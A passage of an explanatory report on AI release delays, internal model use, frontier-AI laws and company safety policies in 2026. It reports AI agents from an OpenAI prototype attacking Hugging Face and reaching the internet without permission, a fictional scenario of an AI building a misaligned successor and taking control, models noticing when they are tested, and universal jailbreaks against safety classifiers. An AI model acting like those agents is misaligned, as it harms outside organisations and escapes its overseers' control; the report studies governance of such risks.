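Society can notice and learn about a model without a general release. Anthropic published a long safety report on Mythos Preview, and within two months of the announcement the US government had issued an executive order on powerful models. Anthropic had discussed the order with officials while they drafted it. But Garrity, who couldn't test the model, suspected in April that Project Glasswing was marketing, and he was still sceptical in November. A public release would have settled much of that dispute in a few days.

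The author thinks models as strong as Mythos pose little risk of a global catastrophe, and would have released it soon after Anthropic trained it. Anthropic agreed that this risk was low but withheld the model to prevent attacks on banks, hospitals and other organisations. Such attacks can do great damage without endangering humanity, and someone who gives them much weight can accept everything the essay says about takeover and still think Anthropic was right.

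Others draw a stricter conclusion from the same premise. When Dario Amodei proposed in June that governments should block or reverse the release of unsafe models, Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI replied that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI, not only its deployment. By contrast, the AI Futures essay would let companies build quickly as long as they also released quickly, at least until models could nearly do AI research themselves.

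### Training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had made a related case in 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected that a company close to building AI as capable as people would be tempted to hide it, even from much of its own staff. Only a small group could then look for signs of misalignment, and it would be under pressure to keep going. Independent experts couldn't correct its mistakes because they wouldn't know there was anything to examine. Secrecy would also let that group decide whose interests the AI served without any court or parliament knowing.

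The fictional scenario *AI 2027* describes how this could go wrong. An AI system called Agent-4 takes over a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. Only the company and a few senior officials see this happen, while the public uses models that are months behind. By December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5, although its descendants kill no one until 2030. A check on the models released to the public would have come far too late. The scenario shows how the parts of the argument fit together, but it is not evidence that they are true.

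Kokotajlo objects to secrecy, and a company can answer much of that objection by disclosing information about a model without releasing it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview secret for six weeks. After that, the company still withheld the model, but outsiders knew that it existed, how well it had done in tests and how it sometimes misbehaved. However, disclosure doesn't give outsiders the power that comes with using a model, and the public has to trust the company to describe it honestly.

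### What a delay can do

Delaying a model's release helps most against near-term misuse, because defenders need time to fix flaws. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. That figure is probably too low, since it can include only flaws that have already been fixed. Users then have to install the fix. A well-run company can get through much of this process with a head start of a few months.

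The AI Futures essay accepts this. It argues that delay reduces misuse in the short term, has an unclear effect over the next one to five years, and probably does harm after that. Over the longer period, defenders also benefit from wide access to strong models, and developers learn from real attempts at misuse. The answer may differ between subjects, because defenders need to discuss hacking with a model to do their work, but few people legitimately need detailed help with dangerous viruses. A company can therefore release a model that refuses such requests about biology without hindering defenders much, instead of withholding the whole model.

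Releasing a model also helps rivals, who can use it in their own research or train on its answers. The essay calls this perhaps the greatest disadvantage of releasing models early. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview in February, every competitor could have bought some of the help that Anthropic's researchers were getting.

But a delay denies this help only to competitors, because the company that built the model continues to use it. Whether this makes the world safer depends on what the leader does with its advantage. A leader that feels secure might spend more time on safety, consistent with race models in which teams take more risks when a rival is close. Or it might just get further ahead, which would increase the danger of concentrated power. Companies may be able to avoid part of the choice between releasing a model and withholding it by releasing it with classifiers that turn away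 requests to help build frontier AI, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Delay may also have a political use, because a company or government that has learned to hold back releases may then find it easier to hold back training. The AI Futures piece calls this quite possible, and its only request is that people who support delay for this reason say so. Events in 2026 offer some support, since Anthropic withheld a model in April and postponed a training run in November. However, the Hugging Face attack came between the two and probably did more to change minds.

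### Stored-up capability

A long delay can create an overhang, a store of capability that later reaches the public all at once. A constant delay doesn't do this, because it makes every model late without making the jump from one release to the next any larger. The danger arises when the delay ends suddenly, for example if someone steals the withheld model, a rival publishes the weights of an equally strong one, or a company short of money releases everything it has.

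Hacking ability is the clearest current example, because Fable 5's classifiers still limit the public to an older model's level. If Anthropic treated each later generation the same way, the gap between what its models can do and what the public can use would grow with every launch. A universal jailbreak, Anthropic's term for a single technique that defeats the classifiers for all kinds of hacking request, would then make several generations of progress available in a day. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it restored the model, but it thinks that fully protecting any model is probably impossible.

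A company that wanted to give defenders the largest possible advantage could keep its public models far behind its internal ones for years. The AI Futures essay argues that companies would probably lack the discipline for this, since every month of delay costs them sales. If they gave up halfway, society would face a larger jump in capability with less preparation than if they had released each model promptly. The strategy also fails if one capable rival doesn't follow it.

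### An illustrative example with a six-month cycle

This example uses invented numbers to show how delaying release interacts with the pace of research. A company finishes a new model every six months, each better than the last. The public is "behind" whenever the company has a finished model stronger than anything people outside can use. As soon as a model is finished, the company's researchers use it to help develop the next one, unless the company decides otherwise.

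| Policy | Months between models | Months the public is behind | Share of the time | Months of research by a model the public can't use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release after one month | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1 |
| Release after five months | 6 | 5 | 83% | 5 |
| Release after five months, finish the successor four months later, and do no research with the model before its release | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |

Extending the delay from one month to five gives defenders four more months. It also means that the public can use the company's best model for only one month in six, and that a model no outsider can use does most of the work on its successor.

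The third policy gives defenders the same five months. The public is still behind half the time, which is much worse than under the first policy. But no unreleased model helps to build the next one, so the company can't build several generations before anyone outside has examined the first. Released models still contribute to research, but outsiders have at least had a chance to find their faults.

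Under the third policy, the company finishes six models in five years instead of ten, while a rival that ignores the policy still finishes ten. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the AI Futures author would prefer a version that slows the company less, in which it releases each model before using it for research. If it waited a month after release, the company would lose about a month of research per model, but defenders would lose most of their head start. The choice between the two depends on whether one is more afraid of criminals with the new model or of what the company might build with it.

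Anthropic's policy of November 2026 lies between the second and third rows. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, postponed its next training run by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the release pause lasted, say, five months, the public would be behind Anthropic for five months out of seven and a half, or 67% of the time, and the unreleased model could do four and a half months of research before outsiders could use it.

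Fourteen days is enough for a company to run more tests, but it removes only a tenth of the unseen research in this example. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that the wait doesn't apply to work on alignment, security and safety, and that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. It also says that nobody outside saw the original date of the postponed training run. Embedded evaluators could check such things if Anthropic let them, and what they found would matter more than how long the wait is. Customers notice within hours when a company withdraws a model, but they can't tell whether its researchers are using one.

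## Where laws and company policies draw the line

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that covers frontier models. All three laws place their heaviest duties on release, though each also covers some models that a company uses only internally. Several company safety policies go further in places by setting conditions for stopping training. But companies write these policies themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

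### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act follows the pattern of product safety law, in which duties begin when a product reaches the market. Its two main triggers are placing a product on the market and putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying the system "for own use". The second trigger seems to cover a company that builds an AI system and gives it only to its own staff.

However, the Act distinguishes systems from models. A general-purpose model is the trained network, and a system is something built around it, such as a coding agent with access to files and tools. For models, the Act mentions only placing on the market. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper argue that most internal models are still covered. They rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into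 a system and puts that system into service. Internal use nearly always involves such a system, because a model can't do much on its own.

This reading is plausible but open to dispute. The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research agents fit this description. A regulator could reply that building the next commercial model is essential to the company's products.

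The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers research, testing and development before a system or model is on the market or in service. The other covers systems built and used only for scientific research, such as a deliberately flawed model that safety researchers make to study. Kwon and Casper think neither exemption protects a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial model development, though they accept the boundaries are untested.

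The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice, published that July, explains how companies that sign it can meet them. Signatories must assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models throughout their life, including before they reach the market. When signatories place such a model on the market, they must also give regulators a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues note that this report must describe how the model has been used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

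Regulators usually learn about a company's internal work on a model only once the company is ready to sell it. If the company never sells the model, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm ZwillGen explains that it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on the largest developers, which must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a release to a few chosen partners can count.

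The law's definition of catastrophic risk in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, not just its release. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Because the definition includes storage, a company has to consider the theft of a model that nobody is using.

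SB 53 also covers internal use. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their assessments and protections when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", as quoted by Counsel Stack. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use assessments.

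Those summaries are confidential. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments. Lawmakers removed that requirement, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of that size hardly increases the share of the harm that a company bears, so the law has to work mainly through publicity and the company's wish to comply.

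Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also give employees who work on such risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments bring it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York also requires reports before release, a review before "extensive" internal use and confidential quarterly summaries. The act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the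 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. They must also register with New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, so this duty can begin before a model exists. They must renew the registration every two years. The state learns from it which companies to watch, but not which models they have. But New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it has no whistleblower protections like California's.

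Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress could also override the two laws, and a draft bill from Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of state law.

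### Where research ends and deployment begins

All these laws assume that a company finishes a model before putting it to work. Kwon and Casper's main objection is that AI companies no longer work in this order. A model that writes training code for its successor is in use, because the company relies on its code, but it is also part of research and development, because that code is for producing the next model. The company can describe the activity either way, and legal duties may apply under only one of the descriptions.

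California and New York try to avoid the problem by regulating "extensive" internal use, but neither defines the term. It could refer to how many people use a model, how long they use it or how much the company depends on it. For example, only a small number of staff used the OpenAI research prototype that attacked Hugging Face in July, but hundreds of agents running on it took part in the attack. Whether its use was extensive could depend on whether one counts people or agents.

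Defining deployment precisely would create its own problems. If lawmakers counted every experiment as deployment, they would burden researchers testing whether a model is safe, but if they exempted all research, companies could exempt their most consequential systems by calling them research. Kwon and Casper suggest considering whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems, and whether it runs with weaker safeguards than customers get. Regulators would still depend on the company to report these things truthfully. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could catch harmless models that use a great deal of computing and miss dangerous ones that use very little.

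Another gap is that a model can change after it has been assessed. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it a little every day in February and connects it to more internal tools. By March the model may be able to do things that nobody assessed. Under the state laws, the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose between quarterly summaries. Under the EU's Code, it is supposed to do a new assessment when it has reason to think its earlier safety case no longer holds, but it can regard each small change as unimportant.

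Maheshwari and colleagues propose a simpler rule that would require a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The rule would have applied to Mythos Preview in February, six weeks before the public knew about it. It would help less with a model that improves a little every day.

Regulators also have trouble finding out which models exist. An agency normally establishes that a law covers a company before demanding information, but with internal models it may need the information to establish that the law applies. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would have to know whom to ask. It would also ban deployment by companies that don't comply, but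 it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that used its model only internally could therefore break the law for years without triggering the ban.

Kwon and Casper go slightly too far when they write that internal use produces no signals outsiders can see. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, but the signal was the harm itself. Incident-reporting laws have the same limitation. If the deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its agents, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, well before both deadlines. But its staff had known since late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, and an earlier report would have been much more useful.

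Even companies that report on time may reveal little. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a company must disclose about internal use. They suggest asking companies how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process human experts review, and how much of the computing used to run models goes to internal ones. Some answers would help competitors, so the researchers propose that companies give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders and publish only summaries.

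### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. No law requires such a pause. A version from May 2025 set conditions under which Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model, so the policy applied to models that nobody was using as well as to those on sale.

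Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. In the current version, 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic explains that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

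The recommendations differ greatly from Anthropic's own plan. For models that could automate AI research, the recommendations include protecting the weights at roughly level 4 on RAND's security scale and having controls that even the chief executive couldn't get around. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and regular checks for misaligned behaviour. In December, Anthropic's security was still below level 4.

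Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection and delay for as long as that takes.

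Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the models of competition suggest companies are most tempted to cut safety work. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and since April its policy has stated that it remains free to do so, though it would have that freedom without the policy.

The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress would have to double in speed, probably because of automated research. If effective computing normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, which is two years' progress in one. In July Anthropic clarified that AI doesn't cross the threshold merely by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic admits that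 the threshold has been hard to define.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. An Anthropic insider took a milder view in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the release. The insider pointed out that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed the company to withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise. Both can be right, and the episode shows how little outsiders can rely on a company's promise when the company can revise it.

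Version 3 of the policy gives Anthropic weaker reasons to stop but requires it to disclose more about its internal models. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already covered. The report must include any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses risks well beyond those it has previously described, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic itself makes most of the judgments that trigger these duties.

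### Does Anthropic's compliance framework bind internal use?

SB 53 gives some company promises legal force. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to the text quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A company can therefore be penalised for breaking the promises in its framework, which gives it a reason to promise less.

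Anthropic created a separate document for this purpose, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It announced the framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said that the framework would serve legal requirements while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The company praised the law for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their safety commitments later. Two months afterwards, it openly dropped its promise to pause. It didn't have to change its compliance framework to do so, because the promise was part of the voluntary policy.

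Nathan Calvin, the critic Dario Amodei replied to in October, objected that the compliance framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. According to thezvi, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic's announcement neither confirms nor refutes Calvin's criticism. It lists sabotage by AI and loss of control among the risks that the framework covers, and both can arise inside a company, but it mentions no condition that would stop Anthropic from using a model internally. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, but not to name a point at which it would stop. Calvin could therefore be right even if Anthropic fully complies with the law, in which case both the law and the company's document are weak on this point.

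OpenAI made the same division in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements and kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice real help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

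OpenAI won't release a model it rates High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, but developing the model requires only appropriate security controls. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework therefore applies mainly to release, except at the Critical level.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical in cybersecurity. By then OpenAI had paused some training because of the Hugging Face attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing another version of the framework.

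The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. This clause depends on a rival's release, whereas Anthropic's conditions depend on what rivals have built or will soon build. That is harder for Anthropic to find out, but closer to the point where many of the risks begin. An early review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed OpenAI's attention to misalignment during internal use but judged that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

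Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. METR's December 2025 comparison lists version 3.0 of the framework among the policies with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

METR compared 12 company policies. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver had conditions only for halting deployment. Anthropic is counted in both groups because METR described the policy that Anthropic replaced in February.

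### The rules by stage

| Instrument | Training and research | Internal use | Release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code signatories assess risks throughout a model's life. The Act exempts some research and testing. | Covers systems put into service for a company's own use. Coverage of models is less certain. | Detailed report to regulators | Duties for general-purpose models in effect since August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary |
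| California's SB 53 | Published framework on catastrophic risk | Review before "extensive" use; confidential quarterly summaries | Public transparency report | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration before developing a frontier model in the state; published framework | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Delay promised only if Anthropic leads or all relevant rivals are careful | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models | Same conditional delay; analysis of significantly more capable models | Voluntary; in effect since July 2026 |
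| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 | Security controls for High models; safeguards for Critical ones | Safeguards for Critical models, released or not | No release of High models without sufficient safeguards | Voluntary; under revision in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Conditions for halting development | Capability levels for automated research and misalignment | Conditions for halting deployment | Voluntary; version current in December 2025 |

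None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

### Why regulators start with release

A release is easier to regulate than research because outsiders can see it. It has a date, so a law can require a report beforehand and an official can check whether the company published one. Users complain when something goes wrong and can testify in court. Rivals and journalists also examine the product without the regulator's help.

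Internal use offers none of this, but regulators in other industries do act before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their plans for clinical trials before testing begins. Similar oversight of AI would need skilled inspectors and secure ways to handle trade secrets. It would also create new risks, since those secrets could be stolen from the inspectors as well as from the company.

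Regulating mainly at release leaves the public less protected against theft of the weights, accidents in testing and misuse by staff. If selling a model requires months of checks but internal use requires none, it may also give companies a reason to use the model more for their own research while they wait. A rule meant to make AI development more careful could then increase the amount of research done by models that no outsider has examined.

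Regulators could use their control over releases to influence what happens before release. Kwon and Casper discuss, among other penalties, barring a company from releasing models until it shows that it is following the rules on internal use. This threat would be serious for Anthropic or OpenAI, which need sales to pay for computing, but would matter little to Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing on sale, or to a secret government programme.

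It would also depend on someone, most likely an employee, finding out that a company had broken the rules. California protects employees, but not contractors, who work on critical safety risks and report a problem. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

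## Slowing capability growth instead of release

In the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, thousands of scientists and business people asked laboratories to pause the training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. The signatories did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which it had launched earlier that month.

Many critics thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing. They expected companies to take more than six months to prepare their next large training runs anyway, and to carry on as before once the pause ended. When an online forum held a debate about pausing AI later that year, nobody argued for a six-month pause.

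In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would do harm because safety research needs capable models to study. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and they produced mostly theory and toy experiments. Belrose also thought that work on making models safe was almost inseparable from work on making them capable, so banning capability work would hold back safety work.

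### Unused computing power

Another objection was that computing power would build up during a pause. Chip makers would keep producing and improving chips, so companies could train much larger models after the pause than before it.

Suppose the computing power available for a training run doubles every year and all companies pause for two years. If they then continue in steps of the usual size, the pause has delayed AI by two years. But if they use all the computing power that has become available, the first model after the pause gets four times as much as the last one before it, with no models in between to learn from. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* expects the outcome to fall between these extremes but is unsure where. A large jump is more likely if the pause ends suddenly than if it ends gradually.

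A pause that covers only some kinds of research can also backfire. According to the simple model in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, if very powerful AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency could make later progress much more abrupt. Hardware would keep accumulating during the pause, and companies could use it to run more AI researchers from the start.

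If safety researchers need capable models to study, as Belrose argues, a slowdown makes more sense once they have them. Dario Amodei made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models extremely valuable for safety research, and thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

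### Three essays and a staff letter

Three months earlier, in June, Amodei had proposed controls on releasing models but not slower research. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a certificate before they carry passengers. He wanted independent experts to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

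This plan suited the first two dangers better than the last, because a company whose model failed the test for automated research could keep it off the market and still use it to automate research. Amodei asked for strong security to protect model weights, and he accepted that much stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. But he didn't want to write those rules before the danger was clearer.

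On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

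The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. One count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which used LinkedIn to estimate staff numbers, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Nate Soares thought the wording was much too soft. He objected in particular to the idea that better security could contain machines that improve themselves.

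By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown to begin. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and their AI companies agree on limits, and that the United States then seek an agreement with China.

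In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the growth of capabilities. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, so it could stop a company from using a dangerous model even if the company never sold it.

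### Waiting before a model does research

The speed limit would require a company to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version as an experiment.

Amodei chose a waiting period because there is no obvious point at which AI's role in its own development becomes dangerous. For years, companies have used models for ordinary jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might design its successor without anyone understanding the result. A waiting period lets people examine a model before it influences the next one, and regulators don't have to define exactly where useful help becomes runaway self-improvement.

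A wait also has more effect when progress is faster. At a slow pace, two weeks make almost no difference. If models improved as much in two weeks as they once did in a year, a two-week wait would mean working with a model that lagged by what was once a year of progress. People who doubt that AI will accelerate so sharply can therefore accept the rule without expecting to lose much.

In the summer, AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait. Companies could use a model for AI research only about nine months after it finished training. They would then probably release each model to the public before using it for research, which reverses the usual order. Auditors would have to decide which work counted as AI research. The group would prefer to exempt safety research and testing, but not if the exemptions made the rule too easy to evade.

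In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates how much these waits would delay automation. If the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day rule stayed in force throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland calls both sets of figures highly uncertain. They are also on the high side, because a company might not count every small improvement as a new model.

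### A six-week delay that may gain two or three days

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. It moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and said it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. If Amodei is dissatisfied with the progress in January, he will extend the delay.

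Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. The simulation measures a model's capability by its effective compute, *E* = *C* × *S*, where *C* is all the compute ever used for training and *S* is software efficiency, according to *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*.

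Postponing one training run slows the growth of *C* for six weeks, but *S* keeps rising because researchers and their AI agents continue to run experiments. Better software accounts for most of the progress. When training starts, it benefits from everything the company learned during the delay. Delaying a model's use in research has a larger effect because it slows the discovery of better methods.

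The formula probably underestimates the delay. It multiplies all past computing by today's software efficiency, as if a new method could improve models trained before its discovery. A company has to spend computing on the new method to benefit from it. Lifland also thinks the simulation underestimates the delay, though only slightly.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the simulation is roughly right about Anthropic's own progress, the company loses much less than six weeks of its lead. Anthropic could still use the time to make its weights harder to steal, which would protect the new model even if it arrives only three days late.

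### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposed a different way to pace development. Companies would agree on a limit and promise not to train a model beyond it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would decide beforehand what they had to achieve, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning, and would set the next limit once they had achieved it.

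The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Given part of a document, a pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns the correct token a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1. The average error over many tokens is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average error is the same as if it assigned the correct token a probability of 1/2 every time.

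On a test set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 over that range. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which. He also thinks AI might discover much better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, as suddenly as it began to solve open problems in mathematics.

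Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

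| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also warned that companies would find ways to improve the number without slowing down, and would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make models less safe if the training exercises are badly designed. Anthropic's larger recent models did better on automated tests for misalignment than its smaller ones, but the larger models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them.

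Limits based on the amount of computing have a similar weakness. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, many with far less. If regulators count computing the same way, a threshold at that level, like California's, would miss most of them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that laws in several countries relied on the scale of pretraining while companies were turning to other ways of improving models.

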